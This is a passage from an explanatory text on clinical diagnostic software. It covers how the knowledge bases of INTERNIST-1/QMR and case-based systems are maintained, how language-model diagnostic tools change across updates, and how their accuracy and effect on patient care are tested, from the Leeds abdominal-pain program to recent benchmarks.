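The main alternative to collecting cases is to compile disease profiles from the literature, as the Pittsburgh group did for INTERNIST-1 and QMR. Miller describes how a contributor, often a senior medical student, read textbooks and then 50 to 250 journal articles about one disease. A finding could enter the profile only if two separate groups had reported it from patients they had seen themselves. Each profile took two to four weeks of full-time work and had 85 findings on average. The team then reviewed the findings in a seminar led by Jack Myers. By 2010, building and maintaining the profiles had taken about 50 person-years.

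The method did not depend on Myers's exceptional memory. Nunzia Giuse and colleagues gave experts at seven sites the same 109 articles about perinephric abscess, a collection of pus around the kidney, and the experts produced very similar profiles. But the experts did not have to find the articles themselves, and contributors could also differ in which articles they found.

Maintenance became almost daily work. When the program misdiagnosed a patient whose diagnosis was certain, Myers carried out what Miller calls an "autopsy on the system" to look for a gap in the profiles. He filled the gap only if published evidence supported the change, and never adjusted a profile just to make the program pass a test. The group collected about 2,000 test cases over two decades. Every two or three years it reran the textbook cases to check that later changes had not made earlier results worse. It also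 reviewed the literature on each disease every five to ten years, or sooner if something important appeared. The first profile of Legionnaires' disease relied on isolated reports from 1976 and 1977. Myers rewrote it from scratch in 1980, once larger studies were available.

Miller estimates that the known findings of a typical disease change by 1 to 3 per cent a year. Some 500 profiles of 85 findings each would therefore need roughly 400 to 1,300 changes a year. The work was manageable because the group covered findings and left out treatments. An untreated disease produces much the same findings for decades, whereas Miller gives the best treatments a half-life of a few years. After ten years without updates, 10 to 26 per cent of a profile's findings would be out of date, compared with about 90 per cent of a list of best treatments if treatments have a half-life of three years.

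The estimate dates from 2010. Miller noted that knowledge of genetic, immunological and imaging tests was changing fastest, so a profile that relies heavily on such tests will become outdated sooner.

The project did not last, despite its good methods. Miller explains that research agencies pay for innovation and stop when a project needs only continued development. In 1990 Fred Masarie, one of QMR's programmers, left the university to form a company that sold the program. First Databank, a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation, bought the company a year or two later. By 2010 nobody was selling QMR. A buyer should ask who will pay for updates in five years, and whether the hospital can take its cases and corrections elsewhere if the vendor stops.

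### Does a case base update itself?

Advocates of CBR say that it avoids most of this work because the system learns from each new patient. They are partly right, since nobody has to read 250 articles to add a case. But a new case helps only with similar patients, as Nilsson and Sollenborn point out. Suppose a hospital adds 10,000 confirmed cases a year and a disease affects one patient in 20,000. After a year, the system may be much better at diagnosing pneumonia, but there is a 61 per cent chance that the case base still has no example of the rarer disease.

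Old cases also contain old treatments. If a better drug arrived this year and the case base covers ten years, most of a new patient's closest matches will have received the old drug, and adding this year's patients will not change that for a long time. Montani (2011), in *How to use contextual knowledge in medical case-based reasoning systems*, accepts that past recommendations quickly become obsolete and that someone must evaluate old cases before reusing them. But she argues that cases age better than general rules, because a case keeps the circumstances of the original decision and a physician can reinterpret it after new discoveries. Reinterpretation works best if the system can retire a case's treatment but keep its findings and diagnosis, which may remain valid for decades.

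Reinterpreting cases takes time, though. If a clinician needs five minutes to check a case, checking 100,000 would take more than 8,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Searching them is much faster. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of cases, but a modern computer can compare a new case with 100,000 short records in well under a second.

Sometimes the best update is to replace the cases with guidelines. CARE-PARTNER, the Seattle system for transplant patients, used CBR when doctors had little experience of long-term care after a transplant. According to *Case-Based Reasoning as a Prelude to Big Data Analysis* (Marling, Bunescu and colleagues, 2015), specialists later turned the experience of many patients into guidelines, which replaced CBR. The end of the system was therefore at least partly a sign of progress in the field.

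### Methods of cleaning a case base

Maintenance programs can search for cases that deserve attention, using several methods:

- *Removing redundant cases.* In 1995 Barry Smyth and Mark Keane proposed measuring which problems each case can solve. If one appendicitis case leads to the right answer for ten others, the system can delete the ten with little loss, but it must keep the only case of a rare disease.
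- *Finding likely errors.* The program flags a case whose closest neighbours all have a different diagnosis. This may be a mistake or an unusual patient, so a clinician should look at it before anyone deletes it.
- *Using the record of past retrievals.* The program removes cases that it rarely retrieves or that have often led to wrong answers.
- *Retiring cases by content.* When a guideline changes, the program lists every case that contains the old drug or threshold.
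- *Merging similar cases into prototypes.* Montani describes a system that forms some prototypes from its own cases and extracts others from new medical literature, so that published advances also reach the case base.

Removing redundant cases can distort frequencies. If the system deletes ten appendicitis cases and keeps one, appendicitis will look as rare as a disease with a single patient. Storing a count of 11 with the remaining case avoids this.

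Xiong and colleagues tested deleting stored examples based on their past retrievals, combining rules for removing rarely used and unhelpful ones. When answers were checked against the answer key, this cut the collection from 1,012 to 248 examples and raised accuracy from 38.9 to 42.9 per cent. When a language model judged the answers instead, the same combination lowered accuracy from 31.4 to 29.5 per cent. Automatic cleaning therefore depends on accurate information about which answers were right, which a hospital can get only by following up its patients.

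Rarely used cases need special care in medicine, because a case of a rare disease may go unused for years and then be the only one that helps.

### Three ways to update a language model system

A hospital or vendor can update the model itself, the documents it searches or the past cases it searches.

| | Retraining the model | Changing the retrieved sources | Storing past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
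| What changes | The parameters | The guidelines and articles it searches | The patients it searches |
| Who usually does it | The model's developer | The vendor or hospital | The hospital |
| Removing one mistake | Difficult | Delete or replace the document | Delete or correct the case |
| Main risk | Unrelated answers change too | The model mixes old and new advice | One wrong case leads to more |

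Retraining affects everything the model does, but it does not guarantee current answers. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) asked eight models 512 questions on which systematic reviews had changed their conclusion. The models gave the old conclusion 32 to 41 per cent of the time, but there were only three possible answers, so guessing would have matched it about a third of the time. The models' explanations are better evidence of outdated knowledge, because they often cited old reviews.

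*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence because its test had more answer options. Each of its 721 questions about guidelines that had changed offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7 per cent of the time and the outdated one 15.1 per cent, about five times as often as the two wrong answers together. Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at the date when a model's training data ended. This may be because authors have had more time to cite and repeat older guidelines, which therefore appear more often in the training text. A vendor's statement that a model has "knowledge up to 2026" is therefore weak evidence that it knows the guidelines of 2025 well.

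The models were even less accurate when Guan and colleagues asked what an earlier version of a guideline had recommended, reaching only 25 to 54 per cent of their accuracy on current versions. This matters for old cases because a model that is wrong about what was standard in 2015 may misinterpret an outdated treatment as one chosen specifically for that patient.

Changing the sources is faster, since a hospital can replace a guideline the day a new version appears. But in Guan and colleagues' tests, search tools improved results by at most about 14 per cent and sometimes made them slightly worse. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, removed the need to find the right document by giving 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, for 1,709 changes in all. The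 strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0 per cent of cases and gave a clinically correct answer in 91.6 per cent, but its answer fully reflected the change in only 77.9 per cent. Typical errors were leaving out a condition that determines which patients qualify and stating a recommendation too strongly or too weakly.

Some of these omissions are minor. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically wrong. Telling that model to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9 to 4.3 per cent, but did not significantly increase the share that fully reflected the change. The simplest precaution is to remove the old guideline from the search when adding the new one. Zeng and colleagues did not test the new guideline on its own, so it is unknown how much this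 would help.

### Agents that learn from stored cases

Storing past cases comes closest to the retain step of CBR. *Joint Optimization of Reasoning and Dual-Memory for Self-Learning Diagnostic Agent* (Li, Du and Guo, 2026) describes SEA, a program that keeps a limited number of recent cases with their outcomes. When the store fills up, the model turns some of the cases into general rules and deletes those cases. Li, Du and Guo tested SEA on a series of emergency patients. For each patient, the model chose from 200 possible diagnoses, then received the correct one before moving on to the next patient.

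Adding this memory to GPT-5.2, with no retraining, raised its average accuracy from 53.2 to 69.4 per cent. Adding it to a small model that the team had already trained on other diagnostic cases lowered accuracy from 56.8 to 54.2 per cent. SEA, a small model trained to manage its memory, reached 72.1 per cent.

Li and colleagues also report how much each system improved between its first 10 patients and its first 100. GPT-5.2 improved by 17 percentage points with the memory. It also improved by 13 points without the memory, when it could not have learned from earlier patients. Most of the 17-point rise therefore probably reflects which ten patients came first. A vendor's graph of rising accuracy should be compared with results from the same model without memory on the same patients.

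The bigger difference from a hospital is that SEA always received the true diagnosis immediately. There, the diagnosis may arrive months later or never, and the system has to treat other patients in the meantime. A hospital could test how this affects the system by delaying the feedback and making some of it wrong.

Han, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *GSEM*, note that storing experiences as separate records can produce worse results than using no memory. Their program links related experiences and adjusts its rating of each one after feedback. It had the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared, 70.9 per cent with one model and 69.2 per cent with another. Some other programs have a "memory" that does not change with use. The "experience memory" in *ClinicalAgents* (2026), for example, is a fixed collection of guidelines and past cases.

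### When the underlying model changes

A hospital's system can behave differently even if nobody at the hospital has changed it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that a new model, prompt or set of retrieved documents can change a product's behaviour without any visible change in its own code.

New versions often do better on average. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* reports that GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy on 191 practice questions for the UK medical licensing exam rose from 88.0 per cent in June 2023 to 93.7 per cent in December 2024. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, warns that "GPT-4" in published studies refers to several versions that behaved differently, so a buyer should check which version a study tested.

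A chatbot's answers do not always improve over time. Elmaağaç, Özercan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of guideline-based male infertility responses by large language models*, asked three free chatbots the same 88 questions in May 2025 and May 2026. Two urologists rated the answers from 1 to 5 for clinical usefulness without knowing the chatbot or the year. The median rating rose from 4 to 5 for ChatGPT and from 3 to 5 for DeepSeek, but fell from 5 to 4 for Perplexity, which searches the web and cites its sources. The relevant guidelines had barely changed, so new medical knowledge does not explain the fall. The team collected only one answer per question from each chatbot each year, so some differences may be random.

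Individual answers can also get worse while the average improves. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, Gemini changed its answer in seven of 12 scenarios within a year, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some of the new answers were closer to the guidelines and others were further away. Outside medicine, *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a search result is relevant. The regression rate, which measures how much a newer version gets wrong that the older one got right, was 22.6 per cent for the move from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0. A system that uses a language model to pick relevant cases could retrieve different patients after such a change.

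*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a measurement that would predict the new errors a model update introduces, including on programming tests, and found none that worked everywhere. An update can also change the format of the output. In a small manual test of several Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found versions that added explanatory text to code or wrapped the output in an extra layer of data. A change like this could disable a hospital safety check that reads the drug and dose from a fixed place in the output.

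*Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* suggests repeated testing, or running an open model on one's own computers, where the version changes only when the owner changes it. But a fixed version's medical knowledge goes out of date, so the hospital has to rely more on retrieved sources.

### Who should recheck what

*RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of cases and a fresh one. It measures change as the share of requests for which two versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, declining to answer or referring the question to a person. If 20 of 500 test cases change, the measure is 0.04, and a clinician can review those 20. But if the old version answers "pulmonary embolism" and the new one answers "pneumonia", the measure does not include the change, because both versions answered. Testers therefore also need to compare each diagnosis with the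 confirmed one.

The table suggests a division of the work.

| Change | Who rechecks | What they recheck |
|---|---|---|
| New case | A clinician who did not rely on the system's advice | Diagnosis, outcome, duplicates |
| New guideline | A specialist and a pharmacist | Affected cases, dose rules, answers to questions about the change |
| New model or prompt | The vendor before release, then the hospital before switching | All test cases, output format, safety checks |
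| New embedding model | The vendor or the hospital's IT staff, with a clinician | Which cases the search finds for each test patient |
| New laboratory method or units | The laboratory and IT staff | Conversion of values, alarm limits, missing results |

A new embedding model requires re-embedding the whole case base, because embeddings from two different models are not comparable. If the software uses the new model only for new patients, the search will return almost arbitrary cases without any error message.

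These checks take time, so the hospital needs notice of a change and the right to postpone it. The contract should require the vendor to keep the old version running until the hospital has tested the new one. Otherwise the hospital may discover a serious error and have no version to go back to.

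## Testing diagnostic accuracy

A diagnostic program's measured accuracy depends partly on how it is tested. QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-1, put the correct diagnosis among its first five suggestions for 93 per cent of 27 published teaching cases. In the mid-1990s, doctors in Calgary tried it on 154 of their own hospital's patients. It listed the correct diagnosis in its first five for 40 per cent of them when one physician entered the findings and for 36 per cent when another did. The Calgary physicians entered only what a consultant had known at referral, which is when a doctor is most likely to want help, whereas the test on teaching cases used all the information doctors eventually collected.

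### Designing a test

The Calgary team screened the charts of 1,144 consecutively admitted patients. This method keeps testers from picking patients who suit the program. The team then kept the 154 who had come in with an unexplained illness and later had a definite diagnosis. Testers need a definite diagnosis to score the program's answers, but requiring one excludes patients whose illness was never explained, and their doctors may have needed help the most.

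For 17 of the 154 patients, QMR had no profile of the patient's disease. Without those 17, the two scores rise to 45 and 41 per cent. These higher figures measure how well the program handles diseases it covers. But a doctor can't know in advance whether QMR covers a patient's disease, so a buyer should ask for the lower figures, which include all 154 patients.

Who enters the findings also matters. Two doctors copied the findings from the charts, leaving out the admitting physicians' opinions. Two others, who knew QMR but weren't experts in it, translated the findings into its vocabulary without knowing the diagnosis. One of these two users succeeded with 62 of the 154 patients and the other with 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These totals don't show whether they succeeded with the same patients, and in principle there could be no overlap at all. Testers should therefore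 report how often two users get the same result for the same patient. With a language model, they should also run each case several times, because the same text can produce different answers.

To test a diagnostic program, someone who hasn't seen its answers has to establish what was wrong with each patient, preferably from a biopsy, an operation or later follow-up. A test of QMR and a rival program, Iliad, on emergency patients used the attending physician's final diagnosis instead. QMR included that diagnosis in its first five suggestions for 32 per cent of patients, and Iliad did so for 36 per cent. Such a test can't show that a program is better than the physician, because every disagreement counts as the program's error.

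The scoring rule can make a large difference to a program's measured accuracy. In Calgary, the correct diagnosis was first on QMR's list for 23 per cent of patients and somewhere on the list for 65 per cent. Some lists had more than 150 entries, and for one woman with an abscess around the ovary, the correct diagnosis was number 156. A hospital should choose its scoring rule before the test, based on how many suggestions its doctors will read.

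In a fair comparison, doctors get the same information as the program, at the same stage of the illness, and can use their normal reference works. They should also resemble the program's future users. A program for family practices may look poor compared with a professor of medicine but still hold more information about rare diseases than the average family doctor knows. The Calgary study did not compare the program with physicians, so it is unknown whether they would have done better than 40 per cent with the same findings.

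The number of patients limits how precise the result can be. The margin of error for a 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p)/n)

where p is the proportion of correct answers and n is the number of patients. If a program is right for 80 of 100 patients, the margin is about 8 percentage points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 72 to 88 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many patients. PROTOS and the Heart Failure Program each had a test of only 26 cases.

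### INTERNIST-1 and the cases of 1969

Miller and colleagues ran the first systematic test of INTERNIST-1 in 1982, using clinicopathological conferences that Massachusetts General Hospital had published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had run hundreds of cases while developing the program, many from the same journal, so they chose cases from 1969, a year they had never used. They looked up the final diagnoses of 42 cases and rejected 23 because the program had no profile for at least one major diagnosis.

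The group estimated that its profiles covered 70 to 75 per cent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. For a patient with three such diagnoses, the chance that the profiles covered all three was at most 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42 per cent. Rejecting cases with diagnoses outside the profiles was reasonable for testing the program's reasoning, but it made the test far too generous as a measure of the program's usefulness to a doctor.

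The scoring was stricter. A diagnosis counted as correct if the program stated it firmly or ranked it first on an unresolved list, but not if it came second. The group applied the same rules to the doctors who had treated the patients and to the experts who had discussed the cases at the conferences. The 19 remaining cases had 43 major diagnoses.

| Result | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Conference experts |
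|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and firm | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses made | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 found 58 per cent of the diagnoses, the clinicians 65 per cent and the experts 81 per cent. The program missed only three more diagnoses than the clinicians and made slightly fewer wrong ones. Its most common error, made six times, was to attribute a finding to the wrong disease. Once it had settled on a disease, it treated every finding in that disease's profile as explained, so it stopped looking for another cause. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use, and that teaching conferences should not be used to approve a program for that purpose.

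The group did not change the profiles during the test, following Myers's rule against tuning them to test cases. Raising the weight of one finding might correct the diagnosis in a test case but push the right diagnosis down the list for patients outside the test. Even when good published evidence supports a correction, the case that prompted it can't be used to measure accuracy again, because the builders have already used its answer. Similarly, a hospital that rewrites a language model's instructions until the model gets 100 test cases right needs another 100 cases to measure the system's accuracy.

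### Four programs and 105 difficult patients

By the early 1990s, several diagnostic programs were on sale. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases based on real patients and listed the diagnoses they considered reasonable for each. The testers then entered the cases into each program using its own vocabulary.

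The correct diagnosis appeared on the programs' lists in 52 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the program. On average, only 19 to 37 per cent of the diagnoses on a list were relevant. The programs also missed more than half of the diagnoses that the experts had considered reasonable.

But each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had overlooked and judged relevant once they saw them. These suggestions may be the best argument for such programs, and a test that counted only correct diagnoses would not have recorded them. Berner and colleagues recommended the programs only for physicians who could pick out the useful suggestions and ignore the rest.

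*Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Berner, Jackson and Algina, 1996), a follow-up using the same 105 cases, examined how seven scores relate to one another. Programs that listed the correct diagnosis anywhere for a case tended to rank it in the top ten and to include more of the experts' other diagnoses. Success also depended on whether the disease was in the program's knowledge base.

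A program's long lists were no more likely to include the correct diagnosis than its short ones, perhaps because programs produced long lists mainly when the findings were vague and the case was hard. The link between a list's length and its relevance varied by program, as did the link between relevance and the number of useful extra suggestions. A buyer therefore can't infer one score from another and should ask for at least three: how often the correct diagnosis is near the top, how many suggestions are irrelevant, and how often the program adds something useful that doctors had missed.

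### The Leeds program in Copenhagen

In 1971 the Leeds program for abdominal pain was right for 91.8 per cent of about 300 patients, more often than senior clinicians. Five years later, the Leeds group and Bispebjerg Hospital in Copenhagen tried it on Danish patients, and its accuracy was 65 per cent. In a 2024 article that *A Country Doctor Reads* quotes at length, Lea and Jones blame the data rather than the software:

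- The same disease could look different in the two cities. Pancreatitis did, possibly because people drank differently.
- The Copenhagen patients included people with urinary stones or infected fallopian tubes. The Leeds data excluded them because such patients took a different route through the hospital.
- Danish patients described their pain in other ways.

In *A Fascinating and Perceptive Slant on 'Big Data', Machine Learning*, Lilford, who later worked with Tim de Dombal in Leeds, also mentions differences in age, sex and referral.

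Any one of these can seriously reduce accuracy. In the earlier appendicitis example, doctors recorded that the pain had moved to the lower right in 30 of the 40 patients with appendicitis and 12 of the 60 without it, so the program computed a 71 per cent probability of appendicitis for a patient with this finding. Suppose a second hospital also has 40 patients with appendicitis in every 100, but its patients describe their pain differently, so doctors record the finding in 20 of the 40 and 24 of the 60. The true probability there is 20/44, or 45 per cent, but the program still computes 71 per cent.

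Diseases missing from the program limit its accuracy. If 15 per cent of the new hospital's patients have such a disease, a program that correctly diagnoses 92 per cent of the others will be right for only 78 per cent of all patients.

A program similar to the one tested in Copenhagen also failed in Scotland. *How accurate is computer-aided diagnosis?* (1989) reports a test on 6,962 cases of abdominal pain at three hospitals there. The program was right in 48 to 59 per cent of cases and an amended version in 56 to 62 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the clinicians. The study concluded that programs based on Bayes' theorem had no useful role in diagnosing such pain. Sutton's review in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989) criticised earlier studies of these programs for poor design and selective reporting, so some of the better results may have been overstated.

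A program for diagnosing jaundice also performed poorly in a Swedish hospital. It assigned only 49 per cent of patients to the right one of twelve diagnostic groups, although it was right for 87 per cent when it only had to separate surgical from medical causes. The testers then recalculated its probabilities from their own 144 patients and classified the same patients again, and accuracy rose to 97 per cent. That figure greatly overstates how accurate the program would be on new patients, because it was tested on the same patients used to calculate its probabilities. The improvement does suggest that the main problem had been the data behind the original probabilities rather than the method of calculation.

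Modern statistical programs face the same difficulty. *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* took models for suspected appendicitis in children, trained on data from a hospital in Regensburg, and tested them on patients from Düsseldorf. The two groups of children differed significantly, as did the share of missing values, especially for ultrasound findings and one type of white blood cell. An ultrasound result might be missing because the doctor saw no need for a scan or because nobody was available to do one. A model trained on data where the first reason applies will misinterpret results that are missing for the second.

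A language model is trained on text from many places, which may make it less dependent on one hospital's habits. But the cases a hospital adds to it and the published test results still come from particular patients, so a buyer should repeat the test on local patients.

### Dr. CaBot and CPC-Bench

Cases from teaching conferences are still a standard test for language models. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* introduces CPC-Bench, a benchmark based on 7,102 of these conferences from 1923 to 2025. Its 47,648 questions cover ten tasks, including listing possible diagnoses, choosing the next test, finding the source of a medical claim and interpreting images.

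The builders used it to test Dr. CaBot, the AI diagnostician. For each new case, Dr. CaBot retrieves two similar earlier conferences and gives the experts' discussions to a language model as examples of style. The model, which was OpenAI's o3 in these tests, then searches the journal abstracts up to 25 times before writing its own discussion.

| System | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. CaBot, using o3 | 81% | 68% |
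| o3 alone | 76% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 67% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 71% | — |

Much of Dr. CaBot's lead on the text tasks may come from being better at finding sources. Its first ten suggestions included the right article for 54 per cent of medical claims, compared with 27 per cent for o3 alone. Better retrieval makes its citations more useful but does not show that it diagnoses more accurately.

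Another language model, GPT-4.1, decided whether each list contained the correct diagnosis, because marking thousands of answers by hand was impractical. The builders checked 1,467 lists and found that its decisions matched those of physicians on 86 per cent of them. A gap of one or two points between systems could therefore come from the marking.

Five physicians also compared Dr. CaBot's discussions with those of the original experts. They correctly identified which was which in only 16 of 62 attempts, and they gave Dr. CaBot higher average ratings for the quality of its list, reasoning and citations. The builders designed it to imitate the experts' style, so the physicians' failure to recognise it mainly shows that the imitation worked. The ratings are better evidence, although a well-argued discussion can still reach the wrong conclusion.

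### What published cases leave out

Before a conference begins, someone has already examined the patient, chosen the tests and decided which results to mention. CPC-Bench measures how much this helps by splitting 377 cases into chronological events. After the first event, which might be the patient's months at home before admission, o3's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 27 per cent of cases. By the fifth event, that share had risen by 28 percentage points. A model that does well on the full case may therefore be of little help at the first appointment.

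Normal results also carry information, because a doctor had to think of looking for them. A reader who sees that the lymph nodes were not swollen can infer that somebody suspected a disease that makes them swell. When the builders removed the normal results, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis ranked first fell by about 2 to 3 per cent. The drop is small, but the builders left in all the abnormal results, and doctors had to think of looking for many of those too.

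Conferences tend to present rare diseases and unusual forms of common ones. A model that too readily suggests unusual diagnoses can score well on these cases but lead to needless tests for a family doctor's patients. Conference cases also rarely have the gaps found in ordinary records, such as a missing drug list or an X-ray that nobody has reported yet.

The models' training data may also have included the answers. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, looked for signs of this in OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024. On 143 conferences, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 79.8 per cent of cases published before its training data ended and 73.5 per cent of later ones. The difference could be due to chance, but the percentages imply that only 34 cases were in the later group, so the comparison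 could easily miss a real difference of ten points.

Measured accuracy on the same 143 cases again depends heavily on the scoring rule. The correct diagnosis was first on the list in 52 per cent of cases and somewhere on it in 78.3 per cent. Also counting very close or helpful diagnoses raises the figure to 97.9 per cent.

Unpublished cases are a safer test. Brodeur and colleagues used six from an older study of diagnostic programs. These cases had been kept secret so that nobody could memorise them. The model's median score was 97 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for physicians using their usual references. This large gap fell just short of statistical significance because there were only six cases.

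Dr. CaBot's builders tested it on real unsolved cases, using the newer model GPT-5.4. They gave it the letters referring 72 patients to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for people whose illness remains unexplained after extensive tests. Dr. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 46 cases (64 per cent) and ranked it first in 35 (49 per cent).

Two details weaken this result. The network had reached a diagnosis for only 26 of the patients, and for the other 46 the "correct" answer was its leading hypothesis from reading the records. Some letters also mentioned the diagnosis. In a set of 26 letters that did not, Dr. CaBot named it in eight cases, or 31 per cent. That is less than half the headline figure, but still impressive for patients whose own doctors could not explain their illness.

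### Seventy-six emergency patients

Brodeur and colleagues also ran a test that avoids most of these problems. They picked 76 patients at random from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and took the text of their records as it stood at three stages. The model o1 and two experienced physicians each wrote a list of possible diagnoses from the same text. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

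| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's advantage was largest on arrival, when doctors have the least information. It succeeded with 51 patients at that stage, while the two physicians succeeded with 42 and 38. By admission, it succeeded with only two more patients than the first physician. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department" (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026).

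The comparison was fair for this task because nobody tidied the records first and the scorers could rarely tell the model's lists from the physicians'. However, the scorers disagreed with each other about the exact score almost half of the time, which shows that "very close" is a matter of judgement.

Language models can now do better than experienced physicians at suggesting diagnoses from a written record. o1 is an old model, so current ones are probably further ahead. Language models may also do better on written questions about how to manage patients. On five such cases, o1-preview had a median score of 89 per cent, against 34 per cent for physicians who could use their usual references.

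Although o1-preview outperformed physicians on other tasks, it was not significantly better at listing the diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss in a set of virtual patients. The two physicians who read the emergency records were also at a disadvantage because they could not see or question the patients. Emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment first and who can go home before anyone knows the exact diagnosis.

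Several outside experts raised further objections in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that the study had not examined which patients the model got wrong. The average would not reveal whether errors were concentrated among older people or those who spoke little English. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London doubted that results from Boston apply well to an elderly patient in a London emergency department, the same concern raised by the Leeds program. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey argued that only a prospective study, which enrols patients before anyone knows their diagnosis, can rule out that a model had access to the answers.

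### Finding the facts in the record

In the Boston test, the researchers gave the model the relevant text. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests models as agents that carry out multi-step clinical tasks in realistic electronic health record systems. GPT-5.5, the best model when the benchmark appeared in May, completed 46.3 per cent of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and all the other models completed less than 32 per cent. Models released since then probably score higher.

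The testers ran every task three times, and GPT-5.5 succeeded all three times on 28 per cent of them. With a 46.3 per cent chance of success on every task, it would have done so on only about 10 per cent (0.463 × 0.463 × 0.463). It must therefore be reliable on some kinds of task and almost always fail on others. A hospital can use repeated runs to find out which tasks to give a system.

Planning treatment was also harder than diagnosis. Among the models other than GPT-5.5, the best score was 43.6 per cent on diagnosis and 23.5 per cent on planning treatment. A hospital that wants a system to read the record, find the diagnosis and propose a treatment should test all three steps together, starting from the unedited record.

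## Testing whether care improves

A diagnostic program can be accurate and still leave patients no better off. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly and a program diagnoses 90 correctly. Both are right about 76 patients, so the program adds nothing to those diagnoses. It is also right about 14 of the 20 patients the doctor misdiagnoses, but wrong about four the doctor gets right. If the doctor accepts seven of the 14 useful corrections and two of the four wrong ones, seven patients gain a correct diagnosis and two lose one. The doctor's accuracy then rises to 85 per cent, not 90.

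A corrected diagnosis may not help the patient either. Some of the seven may recover without treatment, and others would have received the same drug under either diagnosis. Testers therefore need to measure changes in doctors' decisions separately from improvements in patients' health. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes how hard it is to choose between these measures. Deaths matter more than changes in decisions, but they are harder to attribute to the software because they have many other causes.

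### Separating the program from the form

Trials of language models often compare physicians who use a model with physicians who don't. This shows whether the whole package helps, but not which part of it. A diagnostic program often comes with a structured form, as the Leeds program did, and sometimes with reports on how often the doctors' past diagnoses were right. Either might improve care with the computer switched off. To find out, testers need several groups of doctors:

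| Group | Form | Feedback on past diagnoses | Program's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | No | No | No |
| Form alone | Yes | No | No |
| Feedback alone | No | Yes | No |
| Form and feedback | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The difference between the full system and usual care shows what a hospital gains by introducing the system, while comparing the last two rows shows what the advice itself adds.

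Trials usually assign doctors or whole clinics to these groups at random, rather than individual patients. If patients were assigned individually, a doctor who learned something from the program's advice on one patient might use it on another in the group without advice, which would make the groups harder to compare. The drawback of assigning doctors or clinics is that patients of the same doctor tend to fare alike, so a hundred patients of one doctor provide less information than a hundred patients of a hundred doctors.

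### Surgeons who improved without seeing the advice

The Leeds program for abdominal pain has an unusually full record of such tests. In the 1971 trial, published in 1972, the program's first-choice diagnosis was right for 91.8 per cent of the 304 patients, compared with 79.6 per cent for the most senior clinician who saw each patient. Where the choice was between appendicitis and non-specific pain, following the program would have led to six unnecessary operations and delayed no necessary ones. The surgeons performed more than 20 unnecessary operations and observed six patients with appendicitis for over eight hours before deciding to operate.

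The figure of six operations for the program is only an estimate of what could have happened, because the surgeons did not see the program's diagnosis while they were deciding on treatment. The group withheld it so that it would not influence them.

The trial continued until August 1972 and covered 552 patients. In 1974 de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported that the program had remained more accurate than the senior clinicians, at 91.5 per cent against 81.2, but that the clinicians had improved markedly during the trial. The share of inflamed appendices that burst before the operation fell from 36 to 4 per cent, and unnecessary operations also fell sharply. After the trial ended, both figures rose back towards their earlier levels.

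If a new scanner or a better surgeon had caused the improvement, it should have lasted. The return to earlier levels suggests that something about the trial was responsible, but not necessarily the program's diagnoses. For at least the first 11 months, the surgeons chose the treatment without seeing the program's diagnoses. But they had to supply precise findings for every patient, and they knew that researchers were recording their own diagnoses. De Dombal and colleagues suggested that the doctors had benefited from constant feedback and the discipline of communicating with a computer.

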